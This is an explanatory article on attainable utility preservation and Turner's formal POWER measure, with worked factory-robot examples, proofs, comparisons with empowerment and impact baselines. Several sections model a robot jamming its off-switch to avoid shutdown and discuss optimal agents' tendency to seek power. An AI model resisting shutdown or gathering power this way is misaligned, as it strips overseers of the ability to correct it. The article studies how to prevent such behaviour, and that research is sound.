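# Formal power as average attainable utility, and its use in measuring impact

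## Side effects, attainable utility and the idea of penalizing power

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the unintended effects of an artificial agent's actions. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed it in 2018. AUP is an impact measure, a rule that scores how much an action changes the world so that a designer can subtract the score from the agent's reward. It scores an action by how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of goals that nobody has asked it to pursue.

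What an agent could achieve across many possible goals is also a fair description of its power. Turner and his co-authors later formalized that description and proved theorems about when optimal agents tend to seek more power. The penalty and the formal measure of power are both built from attainable utilities, but it does not follow that the penalty limits power. Stating that question exactly requires a few definitions.

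### A robot on a factory floor

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent collects these numbers over time. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much reward one step later counts relative to reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

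For example, a robot in the doorway of a factory floor has to deliver a cart of parts to a loading bay. Its reward function gives 1 when the cart reaches the bay and 0 otherwise. The robot can reach the bay in two actions by going straight, which knocks over a vase, or in three by going around the vase. It can also do nothing for a step, an action called the no-op.

The attainable utility of a goal, which textbooks call the optimal value, is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal from its current state. For the delivery goal, the robot's attainable utility in the doorway is 0.9, since the reward can arrive one step after the first action. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the attainable utility if the agent first takes action a in state s. Rolling straight ahead has a Q-value of 0.9, and going round has 0.81. The no-op also has 0.81, because the robot could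 wait a step and then take the straight route.

An agent that maximizes this reward rolls straight ahead. It gains 0.09 by doing so, and the vase appears nowhere in the calculation.

### What the reward function leaves out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the problem with almost the same scene, a robot moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent optimizing it may wreck them for a tiny advantage at the task. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but no designer is likely to think of every way to damage the electrical sockets, walls, other machines and people in a factory. Amodei and colleagues also argued that side effects can be expected to be bad on average, because the world is already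 partly arranged to suit human preferences and disruption tends to move it away from that arrangement.

An agent can cause side effects even when its goal is well chosen. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) cites a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that was cleaning the floors, as its owners wanted, when it ran over animal feces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

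Penalizing violations works well when designers can write down the missing rule. In the experiments of *RLVP* (2026), agents trained only on outcomes learned to complete system-administration and customer-service tasks while breaking rules, such as a requirement to check a precondition before acting. A separate penalty for violations brought them close to zero and kept task success high. That result depends on having rules that can be verified, whereas an impact measure is meant for damage that nobody listed.

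An obvious way to limit side effects is to penalize change in general, for instance the distance between the present state of the world and its state at the start. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such an agent would also resist changes it didn't cause, including those made by other people. Comparing the world with what would have happened had the agent stayed passive removes some of this resistance, but doesn't settle which changes should count. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews an argument that purely physical measures give badly wrong answers. Suppose an AI calculates that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the planets' orbits will shift over a billion years as a result. Measured by displaced mass, that shift would count as a far larger impact than killing everyone on Earth.

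*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggested penalizing the agent's influence, so that it avoids positions from which it could easily do harm. A cleaning robot should preferably not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. The paper offered empowerment as a possible measure of influence. Empowerment quantifies how much information an agent's possible actions carry about its future states. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that this measure would not quite work. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. And an agent penalized for empowerment might smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

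### The attainable utility penalty

Turner used a different quantity in the 2018 post that introduced AUP, published on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout. He treated impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. An agent that makes one paperclip can still do nearly everything it could do before, while an agent that turns the planet into paperclips cannot. The goal is to protect people's abilities, but Turner considered these too complicated to formalize directly and used the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy, which he said also led to better behavior.

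The robot's ability to achieve goals is not an obvious proxy for anyone else's. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argued for a version of this proxy using the example of a robotic factory assistant whose designers have given it a slightly wrong reward function and will correct it later. Spilled paint interferes with every objective that involves a clean floor, a broken vase with every objective that involves vases, and a broken machine with the production of everything it could have made. The correct objective, whatever it turns out to be, is among those affected. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals has therefore probably stayed able to pursue the right one. This inference rests on the empirical claim that attainable utilities for unrelated goals tend to rise and fall together.

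To apply the idea, the designer chooses n auxiliary goals, which are simply further reward functions. Each has its own Q-values, written Q₁ to Qₙ. The agent then optimizes, in place of R:

R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The AUP reward is the task reward minus λ times the mean absolute difference between what the agent could achieve after the action and what it could achieve after doing nothing. The designer sets the weight λ, which is zero or more. This is the form in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The 2019 paper instead divides the sum of the differences by the sum of the no-op Q-values, so that the size of the penalty does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner described starting with a partial goal, such as crossing the room, that does not account for breaking things. AUP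 then subtracts a term for how much the agent is changing its abilities.

Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero under this formula. Partly for that reason, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same step-by-step comparison with inaction. Other baselines are possible and lead to different behavior.

Suppose the factory robot has two auxiliary goals. The first gives a reward of 1 for putting the vase on a shelf, which takes two actions from the doorway (lift, then shelve). The second gives a reward of 0.1 for every step on which the robot is running. At γ = 0.9, a robot that runs forever gets a total discounted reward of 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1 from the second goal. Going round takes the robot one step further from the vase. For now, we assume no one is about to switch it off.

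| First action | Q for the delivery | Q₁, shelve the vase | Q₂, keep running | Mean absolute difference from no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Go round | 0.81 | 0.729 | 1 | 0.0405 |
| Roll straight ahead | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.405 |

The harmless detour has a small penalty because it takes the robot away from something involved in one of the auxiliary goals. The penalty for breaking the vase is ten times as large. By going round, the robot gives up 0.09 on the delivery and avoids 0.3645 × λ in penalty on its first step. Ignoring the small penalties on later steps, the robot will therefore spare the vase if λ is above about 0.25.

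Jamming the off-switch changes attainable utility in the other direction. Suppose a worker in the doorway has a hand on the switch, and the robot will be off from the next step unless it jams the switch now. After a no-op, the vase goal is worth 0, since the robot will never shelve anything, and the running goal is worth 0.1 for the current step. After jamming the switch, they are worth 0.81 and 1. The differences are 0.81 and 0.9, and their mean is 0.855. Jamming the switch breaks nothing and makes both auxiliary goals easier to achieve, but the formula takes absolute values, so gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because the designers must remain able to correct the agent, even if the agent itself remains able to do the right thing.

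Whether the robot jams the switch depends on the weight λ. Jamming it allows a delivery worth at most 0.81, so at λ = 1 the penalty outweighs the delivery and the robot lets the worker turn it off. At λ = 0.5 the robot goes round the vase but still jams the switch, so a designer who had tested it only on vases would have no warning of this.

Both auxiliary goals in this example seem chosen to fit it, since one concerns the vase and the other the switch. Turner and colleagues found that the choice mattered less than this suggests. They tested AUP in five gridworlds, small maps of squares in which an agent could, for example, wedge a crate into a corner or bump into a person on the way to its goal. Each auxiliary goal assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, with no information about crates or people, and as few as five such goals sufficed. The exception was the off-switch map,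 where the version of AUP that looks only one step ahead disabled the switch. After waiting one step, the agent still had time to disable it, so waiting and disabling looked almost the same.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then tested the approach in SafeLife, a much larger test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, and reported that preserving attainable utility for one randomly generated goal was enough to avoid side effects. These results support the claim that attainable utilities change together, at least where the agent acts on nearby things, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that can plan around the penalty.

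### Doing the task without gaining power

*Reframing Impact*, a series of posts that Turner began in July 2019 under the name TurnTrout, asks among other things whether most agents best achieve their goals by seeking power, and how designers might avert catastrophic incentives. Turner conjectured that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe through power-seeking. He gave the core of his answer in a later comment on his 2018 post, where he wrote that an agent without a malicious goal seems to have an incentive to hurt people only as a way to get better at achieving its own goals. If that is right, designers could tell an agent to do its task but not to gain power, and it would have no reason to take anything away from anyone. This would protect other people's prospects even if the agent didn't know who those people were or what they wanted.

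If an agent whose task is to make paperclips were given this instruction, building many factories or copying itself would increase its power and incur the penalty. Doing nothing would avoid the penalty but earn no reward. Turner expected something in between, such as a narrow improvement in how efficiently the agent makes paperclips. He had in mind a trade-off in which the agent's score is its success at the task minus some multiple of the power it gains. The designer starts with a large multiple and lowers it until the agent does something useful.

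Part of the appeal of penalizing power is that nobody has to specify which physical changes matter. An agent that rearranged a cluster of stars that nothing could ever reach would change the universe enormously without changing its own power, which roughly matches how people would judge its impact. The drawback is that the penalty also restrains agents with good goals. Turner accepted that people could not ask such an agent to secure the future of the world single-handedly, because that would take power. A commenter on the 2018 post doubted that such an agent could do much useful work, and thought it hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, safe against every catastrophic plan and still useful in practice.

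"Power" had its ordinary sense in this proposal. Turner presented the proposal as a concept, separate from any formula he had published, and warned that a sound concept of this kind can still fail in execution. The formula in the factory example is one attempt to implement the concept. It contains a list of goals, a comparison with doing nothing, and an average of absolute differences, but no term for power. To find out whether an agent under that penalty would avoid gaining power, one first needs a formal measure of power. The leading candidate is average attainable utility over a whole distribution of goals. One can then check whether the penalty rises when that measure does.

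## Power as average optimal value across goals

One prominent philosophical account of power, the dispositional view, defines it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) bases its formal measure on this view, which fits ordinary judgments. Money helps with most things a person might want, so a rich person is powerful even without spending any of it. Someone in handcuffs has little power because they can pursue very few goals.

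"A range of goals" can be made exact in more than one way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts with the simplest, set inclusion. One situation gives an agent at least as much power as another if, in the first, the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could in the second. This test doesn't require weighing goals against each other, but it often can't rank two situations. A robot that can reach every room except the cellar and a robot that can't leave the cellar each have an option the other lacks, so the test ranks neither above the other. Averaging over goals gives every situation a number, so any two can be compared, but someone must first decide how much each goal counts.

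### An average with two corrections

For a single goal R, the attainable utility V\*(s) measures how well an agent could do from state s. To cover many goals, let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, called a goal distribution. The average optimal value of s, written E[V\*(s)], is the average of V\*(s) when R is drawn from D. Turner and colleagues let rewards depend only on the state, so R(s) is the reward for being in s, and they bound the rewards so that the average exists.

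The agent optimizes separately for each goal, and the resulting values are then averaged. Options have value in this measure because the agent can use different ones for different goals. If the agent instead had to commit to one plan before learning its goal, and rewards had the same distribution in every state, every plan would do equally well on average, so a prison cell would be as good a place to start as a city.

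Turner and colleagues did not stop at average optimal value. They defined POWER, in capitals, as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where the average is again over goals from D. The formula makes two corrections to average optimal value.

Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward. The agent collects that reward whatever it does next, so it reflects no control over the future. Suppose every goal in D gives a reward of 5 for standing on a trapdoor that opens at once, and the pit below has an average reward of 1/2 per step. At γ = 0.5, the average optimal value on the trapdoor is 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. In a building full of exits where every reward lies between 0 and 1, it could not exceed 2. The trapdoor therefore has the higher value, even though an agent standing on it is about to lose all its options. Subtracting the 5 leaves only the 0.5 from the pit.

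The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A robot that gets an average of 1/2 at every step has an average total of 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, although it has the same amount of control in all three cases. After the subtraction, the discount weights on the remaining steps are γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1.

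*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* therefore writes POWER as a weighted average of future rewards rather than a total. The reward an optimal agent would get t steps from now, averaged over goals, has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹. Almost all the weight is on the next step when γ is near 0, and as γ approaches 1, POWER approaches the average reward per step that the agent could get in the long run.

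### A pit, a workshop and a corridor

Turner and colleagues illustrated the measure with three states in a small environment. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so before the draw no state is better than any other. The states can represent places the factory robot might be.

The robot can't leave the pit, so it receives the pit's reward at every future step. That reward is a single uniform draw, which averages 1/2. The pit therefore has a POWER of 1/2 at any discount rate.

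From the workshop, the robot can stay or move to a storeroom next door, and it can remain in either room indefinitely. For each goal, it settles in the room with the higher reward, so at every future step it receives the larger of two draws. The larger draw is below x only if both draws are, which has probability x². Its density is therefore 2x, and its average is the integral of x × 2x from 0 to 1, or 2/3. The workshop's POWER is thus 2/3, again at any discount rate. By the same reasoning, the largest of n draws averages n/(n + 1).

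From the corridor, the robot can stay or step onto a turntable, which returns it to the corridor one step later. The best plan is to go back and forth if the turntable has the higher reward, and to stay otherwise. On odd steps, the robot gets the larger of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On even steps, it is in the corridor under either plan, and the corridor's reward averages 1/2. The odd steps have 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight and the even steps have γ/(1 + γ). The POWER of the corridor is therefore (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 at γ = 0.5.

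| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.5 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corridor | 1.11 | 5.79 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Workshop | 1.17 | 6.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both measures rank the three places in the same order, because under this distribution the subtraction lowers every state's average by 1/2. The rescaling makes the columns comparable. As the robot becomes more patient, the pit's average optimal value rises fivefold, but its POWER doesn't change. The corridor loses POWER because the even steps, on which the robot has no choice, count for more.

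Turner's thesis also gives the formula for an agent that gets the larger of two rewards first and then alternates between the two. For example, a robot might choose which of two rooms to visit first but then have to keep switching between them. The smaller of two uniform draws averages 1/3, so the agent's POWER is (2/3 + γ/3)/(1 + γ). This is 0.56 at γ = 0.5 and falls towards 1/2 as γ approaches 1, because choosing only the order of the rewards adds almost nothing for a patient agent.

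### The range of POWER and its dependence on the discount rate

POWER can't exceed the average, over goals, of the highest reward in the environment. An agent reaches this upper bound if it can move to any state in one step with certainty and stay there. With n states and independent uniform rewards, the bound is n/(n + 1). For independent, identically distributed rewards, the lower bound is the average of a single draw, as in the pit. The thesis shows that, for continuous rewards and γ strictly between 0 and 1, any state with more than one possible future has POWER above this lower bound.

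The same increase in POWER can therefore reflect very different numbers of added options. A robot that can settle in any of 9 rooms has a POWER of 0.9, and with 99 rooms it has 0.99. Going from 9 rooms to 99 adds less POWER than going from one room to two. An agent that already has many options can acquire many more with little increase in POWER, so a limit on that increase may not prevent it from doing so.

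Turner and colleagues proved that POWER has a definite value at discount rates γ = 0 and γ = 1 and is Lipschitz continuous from 0 to 1, which means there is a fixed limit on how fast it can change with γ. If one state has strictly more POWER than another in the limit as γ approaches 1, it also has more at every discount rate close enough to 1. The thesis also claims that the entire ranking of states stops changing near γ = 1, but its proof relies only on continuity, which doesn't rule out two states with equal POWER in the limit repeatedly swapping places as γ approaches 1.

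If an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, for example, entering a room that the agent can leave in one step changes its POWER by at most 0.01, so large changes in a patient agent's POWER have to come from something it can't quickly reverse.

In an environment too large for exact calculation, one can estimate POWER by drawing goals at random, computing the best plan for each, and averaging the results. The thesis bounds the error of this procedure. For rewards between 0 and 1, about 740 sampled goals are enough to bring the estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95% probability. That number doesn't depend on the size of the environment, although the computation needed to find the best plan for each goal does.

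### When one action seeks more POWER than another

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions. At a given state, action a seeks more POWER than action b if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high after a as after b. The definition depends on where actions lead and not on the agent's motives, so an agent can seek POWER by accident.

If the robot does nothing as a worker is about to press its off-switch, it will be off for good. With independent uniform rewards, that state has a POWER of 1/2, like the pit. If jamming the switch leaves the robot with any choice about its future, its POWER afterwards is above 1/2, so jamming the switch seeks more POWER than doing nothing under this goal distribution.

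Which action seeks more POWER can depend on the discount rate. Suppose the robot can either enter the corridor or jump a gap, and the jump lands it in the workshop with probability 0.6 and in the pit with probability 0.4. The expected POWER after the jump is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6. At γ = 0.5, the corridor's POWER is 0.61, so entering it seeks more POWER. At γ = 0.9, the corridor's POWER is 0.59, so the jump seeks more. The two are equal at γ = 2/3.

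We can rank all the actions at a single state by how much POWER they seek, but we often can't rank whole policies this way, because a policy can choose the action that seeks the most POWER at one state and the action that seeks the least at the next. The thesis compares this to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it. It is therefore more useful to ask when an agent seeks a lot of POWER than whether it is power-seeking in general.

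Less intuitively, a more patient robot can gain less POWER by reaching a place with more options. Suppose the robot could settle in any of nine places from a control room, so that its POWER there is 0.9, and that it starts five steps away, at the other end of a tunnel with no side doors. The thesis's formula for forced delays gives its POWER at the start as (1 − γ⁵) × 1/2 + γ⁵ × 0.9. At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.74, so reaching the control room adds 0.16. At γ = 0.99 it is about 0.88, so reaching the room adds only 0.02.

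In the limit where the discount rate γ approaches 1, no action increases an agent's expected POWER, because POWER already includes whatever the agent could go and get. Staying put, where possible, therefore seeks as much POWER as any other action. A person would probably say that the robot gains power when it takes over the control room, but its POWER increases only if γ is below 1, and the size of the increase depends on how heavily the robot discounts the time needed to get there.

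### Comparison with empowerment

Empowerment, which Amodei and colleagues considered as a measure of influence, is older than POWER and involves no goals. In its standard form, the n-step empowerment of a state is the largest number of bits that the agent's next n actions could carry about the state they lead to (the maximum mutual information between the two).

In a deterministic world, empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure by Salge, Glackin and Polani, explains. The pit has an empowerment of 0 bits. The workshop and the corridor both have 1 bit at every horizon n, since from each of them the robot can be in either of two places n steps later. This count doesn't reflect the fact that the robot can stay in the storeroom but not on the turntable.

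Turner and colleagues raised two related objections to empowerment. The first is that somebody has to choose the horizon n, whereas the discount rate already describes how far ahead the agent looks. The second is that letting n grow doesn't avoid this choice, because empowerment may not converge. Suppose the robot must leave a hub for one of two side rooms and return to the hub on the next step. It can be in either side room after an odd number of steps, which gives 1 bit, but only in the hub after an even number, which gives 0. The hub's empowerment therefore alternates between 1 and 0 as n grows. Its POWER, with uniform rewards, follows the same formula as the corridor's and approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

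The other objection is that empowerment can be equal at two states even when one of them offers more control over the future. Suppose the robot can enter one of two buildings, where it goes first to one of two black rooms and then to one of two red rooms, where it stays. In the divided building, the left black room leads only to the left red room, and the right black room only to the right red room. In the open building, the robot can go from either black room to either red room. In both buildings, the robot can reach two rooms at any given future step, so empowerment at the entrance is 1 bit however many steps ahead it is measured. But a goal that rewards the left black room and the right red room is fully attainable only in the open building. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 2/3 at the entrance to the open building and about 0.62 at the entrance to the divided one.

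These cases are problems for the standard definition of empowerment more than for the idea behind it. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that empowerment could be adjusted to handle them, perhaps by measuring the information between actions and the agent's whole trajectory instead of its state at one moment. By that measure, the open building has four possible trajectories and so 2 bits of empowerment, while the divided building has 1 bit. They still considered POWER better suited to MDPs because its definition uses optimal value.

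Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) developed the adjustment further in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. In their version, the agent chooses among policies that react to what happens, rather than fixed sequences of actions, and the discount rate sets a random stopping time, which removes the arbitrary horizon. They also proved a result about an agent that has a set of skills, learns a random reward function, and picks the best skill for it. If the number of states is finite and the rewards are independent Gaussian draws that favor no state, the agent's average reward is at least about half the information that its choice of skill carries about its future state. This average reward is closely related to average optimal value.

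The two measures can rank states differently despite the lower bound, as an example from Ji and colleagues shows. An agent can reliably reach either of two final states from one starting point, while from another it can aim for any of three but may land in the wrong one. Empowerment is higher at the first starting point, but the average reward of the best skill is higher at the second. The lower bound itself can fail if the goal distribution favors some states over others, because an agent may have precise control over things that none of its likely goals involve.

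Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, similarly object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they regard as a key aspect of power. Their alternative measure of a person's power starts with the discounted probability that the person would attain each goal on a list. It raises each probability to an exponent above 1, adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent gives extra weight to reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

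Heitzig and Potham sum over goals instead of averaging as POWER does, so including a goal that the person has no chance of attaining doesn't change their measure. Including such a goal in D would lower POWER. Their measure also uses a model of how people actually act, whereas POWER assumes optimal plans.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures how far empowerment and goal attainment diverge in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, an agent chose one of eight actions, which led by chance to one of five outcomes, each counted as a goal. In this one-step setting, the paper's goal-based score ranks states exactly as average attainable utility over the five goals would. The score's average rank correlation with empowerment (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, so the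 two agreed on the order of roughly four in five pairs of states.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues pointed out that this simulation favors agreement because every outcome is a goal, so no influence is useless. They also constructed a case without this feature. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface lets the person flip any of seven switches, or none, at each step, but blocks all four goals. A second interface freezes the switches and lets the person attain any of the goals with certainty. Empowerment is 9 bits with the first interface and about 3.7 bits with the second.

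Average attainable utility over the four goals is 0 with the switchboard and 1 with the working interface. This is clearly the better assessment, but only because the average is over goals that matter to the person. If D gave an independent random reward to every arrangement of the switches, the switchboard would also offer a good deal of POWER.

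## What counts as a change in power

An agent has some amount of POWER in every state, so whether an action changes its power depends on the situation used for comparison. Reasonable choices can give opposite answers. The change must also be in the agent's ability across many goals, which can change independently of its prospects for the goal it is actually pursuing.

### Prospects for one goal and ability across many

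With γ = 0.9 and a perfect model of the factory, the factory robot in the doorway expects 0.9 from the delivery and rolls straight ahead. Its attainable utility for the delivery is then 1, because its next action earns the reward. Viewed from the doorway, a reward of 1 one step later is still worth 0.9, so the robot has gained nothing it didn't already expect. Likewise, for any optimal agent that can predict every outcome, the reward it has collected plus the discounted value of what remains stays constant along its path. If outcomes are partly random, this total can change by chance, but the expected change is zero.

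Breaking the vase greatly reduces the robot's ability to achieve other goals. In the doorway, shelving the vase is worth 0.9 and running is worth 1, an average of 0.95. Once the vase is broken, the two goals are worth 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. The average falls even though the robot foresaw this perfectly, and it can also rise with perfect foresight. The robot that walks through the tunnel to the control room knows from the start where it will end up, and its POWER still rises from 0.74 to 0.9.

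An agent with extremely good beliefs can lose average attainable utility by doing something irreversible, but its impact on itself stays fixed. Turner's series *Reframing Impact* describes impact as a change in one's ability to get what one wants. If we take the agent's own goal and compare each moment with the one before, an optimal agent with perfect foresight has no impact on itself. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, at first confused these two quantities. He said on a podcast that attainable utility across many goals was a good but imperfect formalization of power, because an agent with extremely good beliefs would never see its power change. He later corrected himself.

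Shah's objection still applies to one version of the proposal, in which designers drop the auxiliary goals and penalize an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. In a deterministic world, an optimal agent never revises its estimate of the reward it will accumulate, so it would never incur the penalty. Shah thought the penalty would mostly discourage suboptimal agents from pursuing long-term reward. He considered this closer to telling an agent to settle for a good enough result than to limiting its power.

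Turner replied that his proposal concerned power as people perceive it, meaning opportunities that an actor of roughly human ability could notice and use. An agent that acquired a lot of money would have gained power in this sense even if it had always known the money was coming. Shah answered that many instructions, including "be nice" and "follow norms", would solve the problem if an agent could follow them as people intuitively understand them. He accepted that power may be easier than niceness to formalize without reference to humans, but such a formalization is again open to his objection. Turner eventually described his claim as narrow. He thought the concept was correct but considered this only mild evidence that an implementation would restrain a superintelligent agent.

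A reader replied differently, with a point that also applies to the formal measure. The zero in Shah's argument depends on comparing each state with the previous one. If we compare acting with doing nothing, the perfectly informed robot does have an impact, even on its own goal. For the delivery, rolling straight ahead is worth 0.09 more than doing nothing.

Shah defended the previous moment as the natural comparison, because people feel an impact when they learn something new about their future. The reader agreed that this works for measuring the total impact on a person from all sources. But if one passenger on a crowded bus steps on your foot and another steals your wallet, a comparison with the moment before you boarded can't separate their effects. To isolate the thief's effect, you have to compare the ride with the same ride in which the thief does nothing. An impact penalty is supposed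 to cover what the agent causes, so it needs this second kind of comparison.

### No action is an expected gain at γ = 1

The choice of comparison matters just as much for POWER. At γ = 1, no action raises an agent's expected POWER, and an agent that can stay in its current state keeps all its POWER by doing so (Proposition F.219 in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*). Using one step to act doesn't change a long-run average, so anything the agent could achieve afterwards already counts towards its present POWER.

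The result is about expected POWER, so an agent can still gain POWER by luck. If a conveyor drops the robot into the workshop or the pit with equal probability, the robot's POWER on the conveyor at γ = 1 is the average of 2/3 and 1/2, which is 7/12. Its POWER will rise or fall by 1/12 when it lands, but the expected change is zero.

Even in a deterministic environment, an agent's POWER at γ = 1 falls when it gives up a long-run possibility that would have been best for some goals. If every state is reachable from every other, no action can rule out such a possibility, and the thesis shows that all states then have equal POWER at γ = 1. So in a factory where the robot can undo everything, none of its actions change its POWER at γ = 1.

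This seems to conflict with the ordinary judgment that a robot gains power by jamming its off-switch. Suppose the robot is in the workshop and a worker has a hand on the switch. If the robot jams the switch, it stays jammed, and the robot can settle in the workshop or the storeroom. If the robot does nothing, it will be off for good. Being off is also a long-run outcome, with its own random reward. Before the robot acts, it can choose among three outcomes, so with independent uniform rewards its POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4. After jamming the switch, it has two outcomes and a POWER of 2/3, and after doing nothing, it has one outcome and a POWER of 1/2.

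Jamming the switch subtracts 1/12 from the robot's power compared with the moment before, but adds 1/6 compared with doing nothing. The ordinary judgment must be based on the second comparison.

### Three baselines

The situation used for comparison is called the baseline. In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues discussed three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, and the state that would result if it did nothing at the current step. AUP uses the third, which they called stepwise inaction.

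A variant of one of their examples shows how the three differ. A vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off the end, and the robot can lift it off the belt. The only auxiliary goal is worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. The table gives the total discounted penalty at γ = 0.9, in multiples of the weight λ, for three things the robot might do.

| Baseline | Let the vase fall | Rescue it and keep it | Rescue it, then drop it |
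|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Never having acted | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Not acting at this step | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |

Using the starting state as the baseline has the same drawback as penalizing change in general, since it gives the robot a reason to stop workers who are scrapping the vase on purpose. Turner and colleagues noted that this baseline can penalize normal changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and in one of their gridworlds it led an agent to block a pallet on its way to a person. This baseline also gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off, since it was on at the start.

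Comparing outcomes with a world where the robot never acted removes the incentive to interfere, but it causes a problem when someone wants the vase saved. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase and λ is 0.5. Keeping the vase intact then incurs a penalty of 0.5 at every step, for a total of 5, because the vase would have stayed broken if the robot had never acted. If the robot smashes the vase one step after rescuing it, it receives the 0.5 penalty only once and keeps the reward. The best plan is therefore to save the vase, collect the reward and then smash it, which researchers call offsetting.

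Stepwise inaction avoids both problems here. The robot is penalized once for the rescue, since the vase would have fallen had it done nothing at that step. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase whole, so keeping it incurs no further penalty, while dropping it incurs a second one. At λ = 0.5, the robot nets 0.5 by keeping the vase and only 0.05 by dropping it. Without a reward for the rescue, it does not interfere with the workers.

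Each baseline assumes something about what keeps the world suitable for the designers' real goal. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already arranged well. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way would arrange it well if the agent didn't interfere. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that these processes, including other people's actions, keep responding to what the agent does, so the current course of events is the right reference at every step.

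Doing nothing at this step can itself cause harm, however. Shah's counterexample compares each driver's behavior with going limp at the wheel. By that comparison, everyone who keeps driving normally has an enormous effect on everyone else by not crashing. Similarly, a robot holding a loaded cart on a ramp incurs a penalty at every step for holding on, because the cart would roll away if the robot did nothing.

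The reader in this exchange suggested comparing a driver with one who had never left the garage. Shah answered that the roads in that comparison would be permanently empty, so ordinary traffic would count as a huge impact, and that outside a simulation it is unclear when the inaction should begin. He suggested using what people had expected the agent to do as the baseline instead. This gives sensible answers about traffic, but it requires a model of human expectations, which may be inconsistent or hard to elicit. Shah agreed that he saw no clear way to program it, and thought that perhaps no natural baseline exists. Stepwise inaction is better seen as a workable choice for environments where idling is safe.

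### Why reversible moves cost little

An agent under a penalty still has to be able to move around. Each step a robot takes across a factory floor brings it closer to some things and further from others, which slightly changes the attainable utility of almost every auxiliary goal. These changes stay small if the robot can quickly undo them.

To see why, let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let s and s′ be two states that the agent can reach from each other in k steps with certainty. For any goal, an agent in s can go to s′ and then do whatever is best from there. It may earn nothing on the way, but it can't earn less than nothing, so

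V\*(s) ≥ γᵏ × V\*(s′)

No attainable utility can exceed 1/(1 − γ), the total from a reward of 1 at every step. Therefore

V\*(s′) − V\*(s) ≤ (1 − γᵏ) × V\*(s′) ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

Swapping s and s′ gives the same bound in the other direction. The last expression equals 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹, which is at most k. The agent therefore loses at most k steps of full reward by being in the worse state. If it can get from one state to the other in fewer than k steps, the bound is smaller.

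For k = 1, the limit is 1 whatever the discount rate γ. The thesis derives this case from a result in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* and uses it to show that penalties for ordinary movement are small. Their size relative to the largest possible difference depends on γ.

| γ | Limit for k = 1 | Limit for k = 10 | Largest possible difference | Ten-step limit as a share of the largest |
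|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 6.5 | 10 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.6 | 100 | 9.6% |
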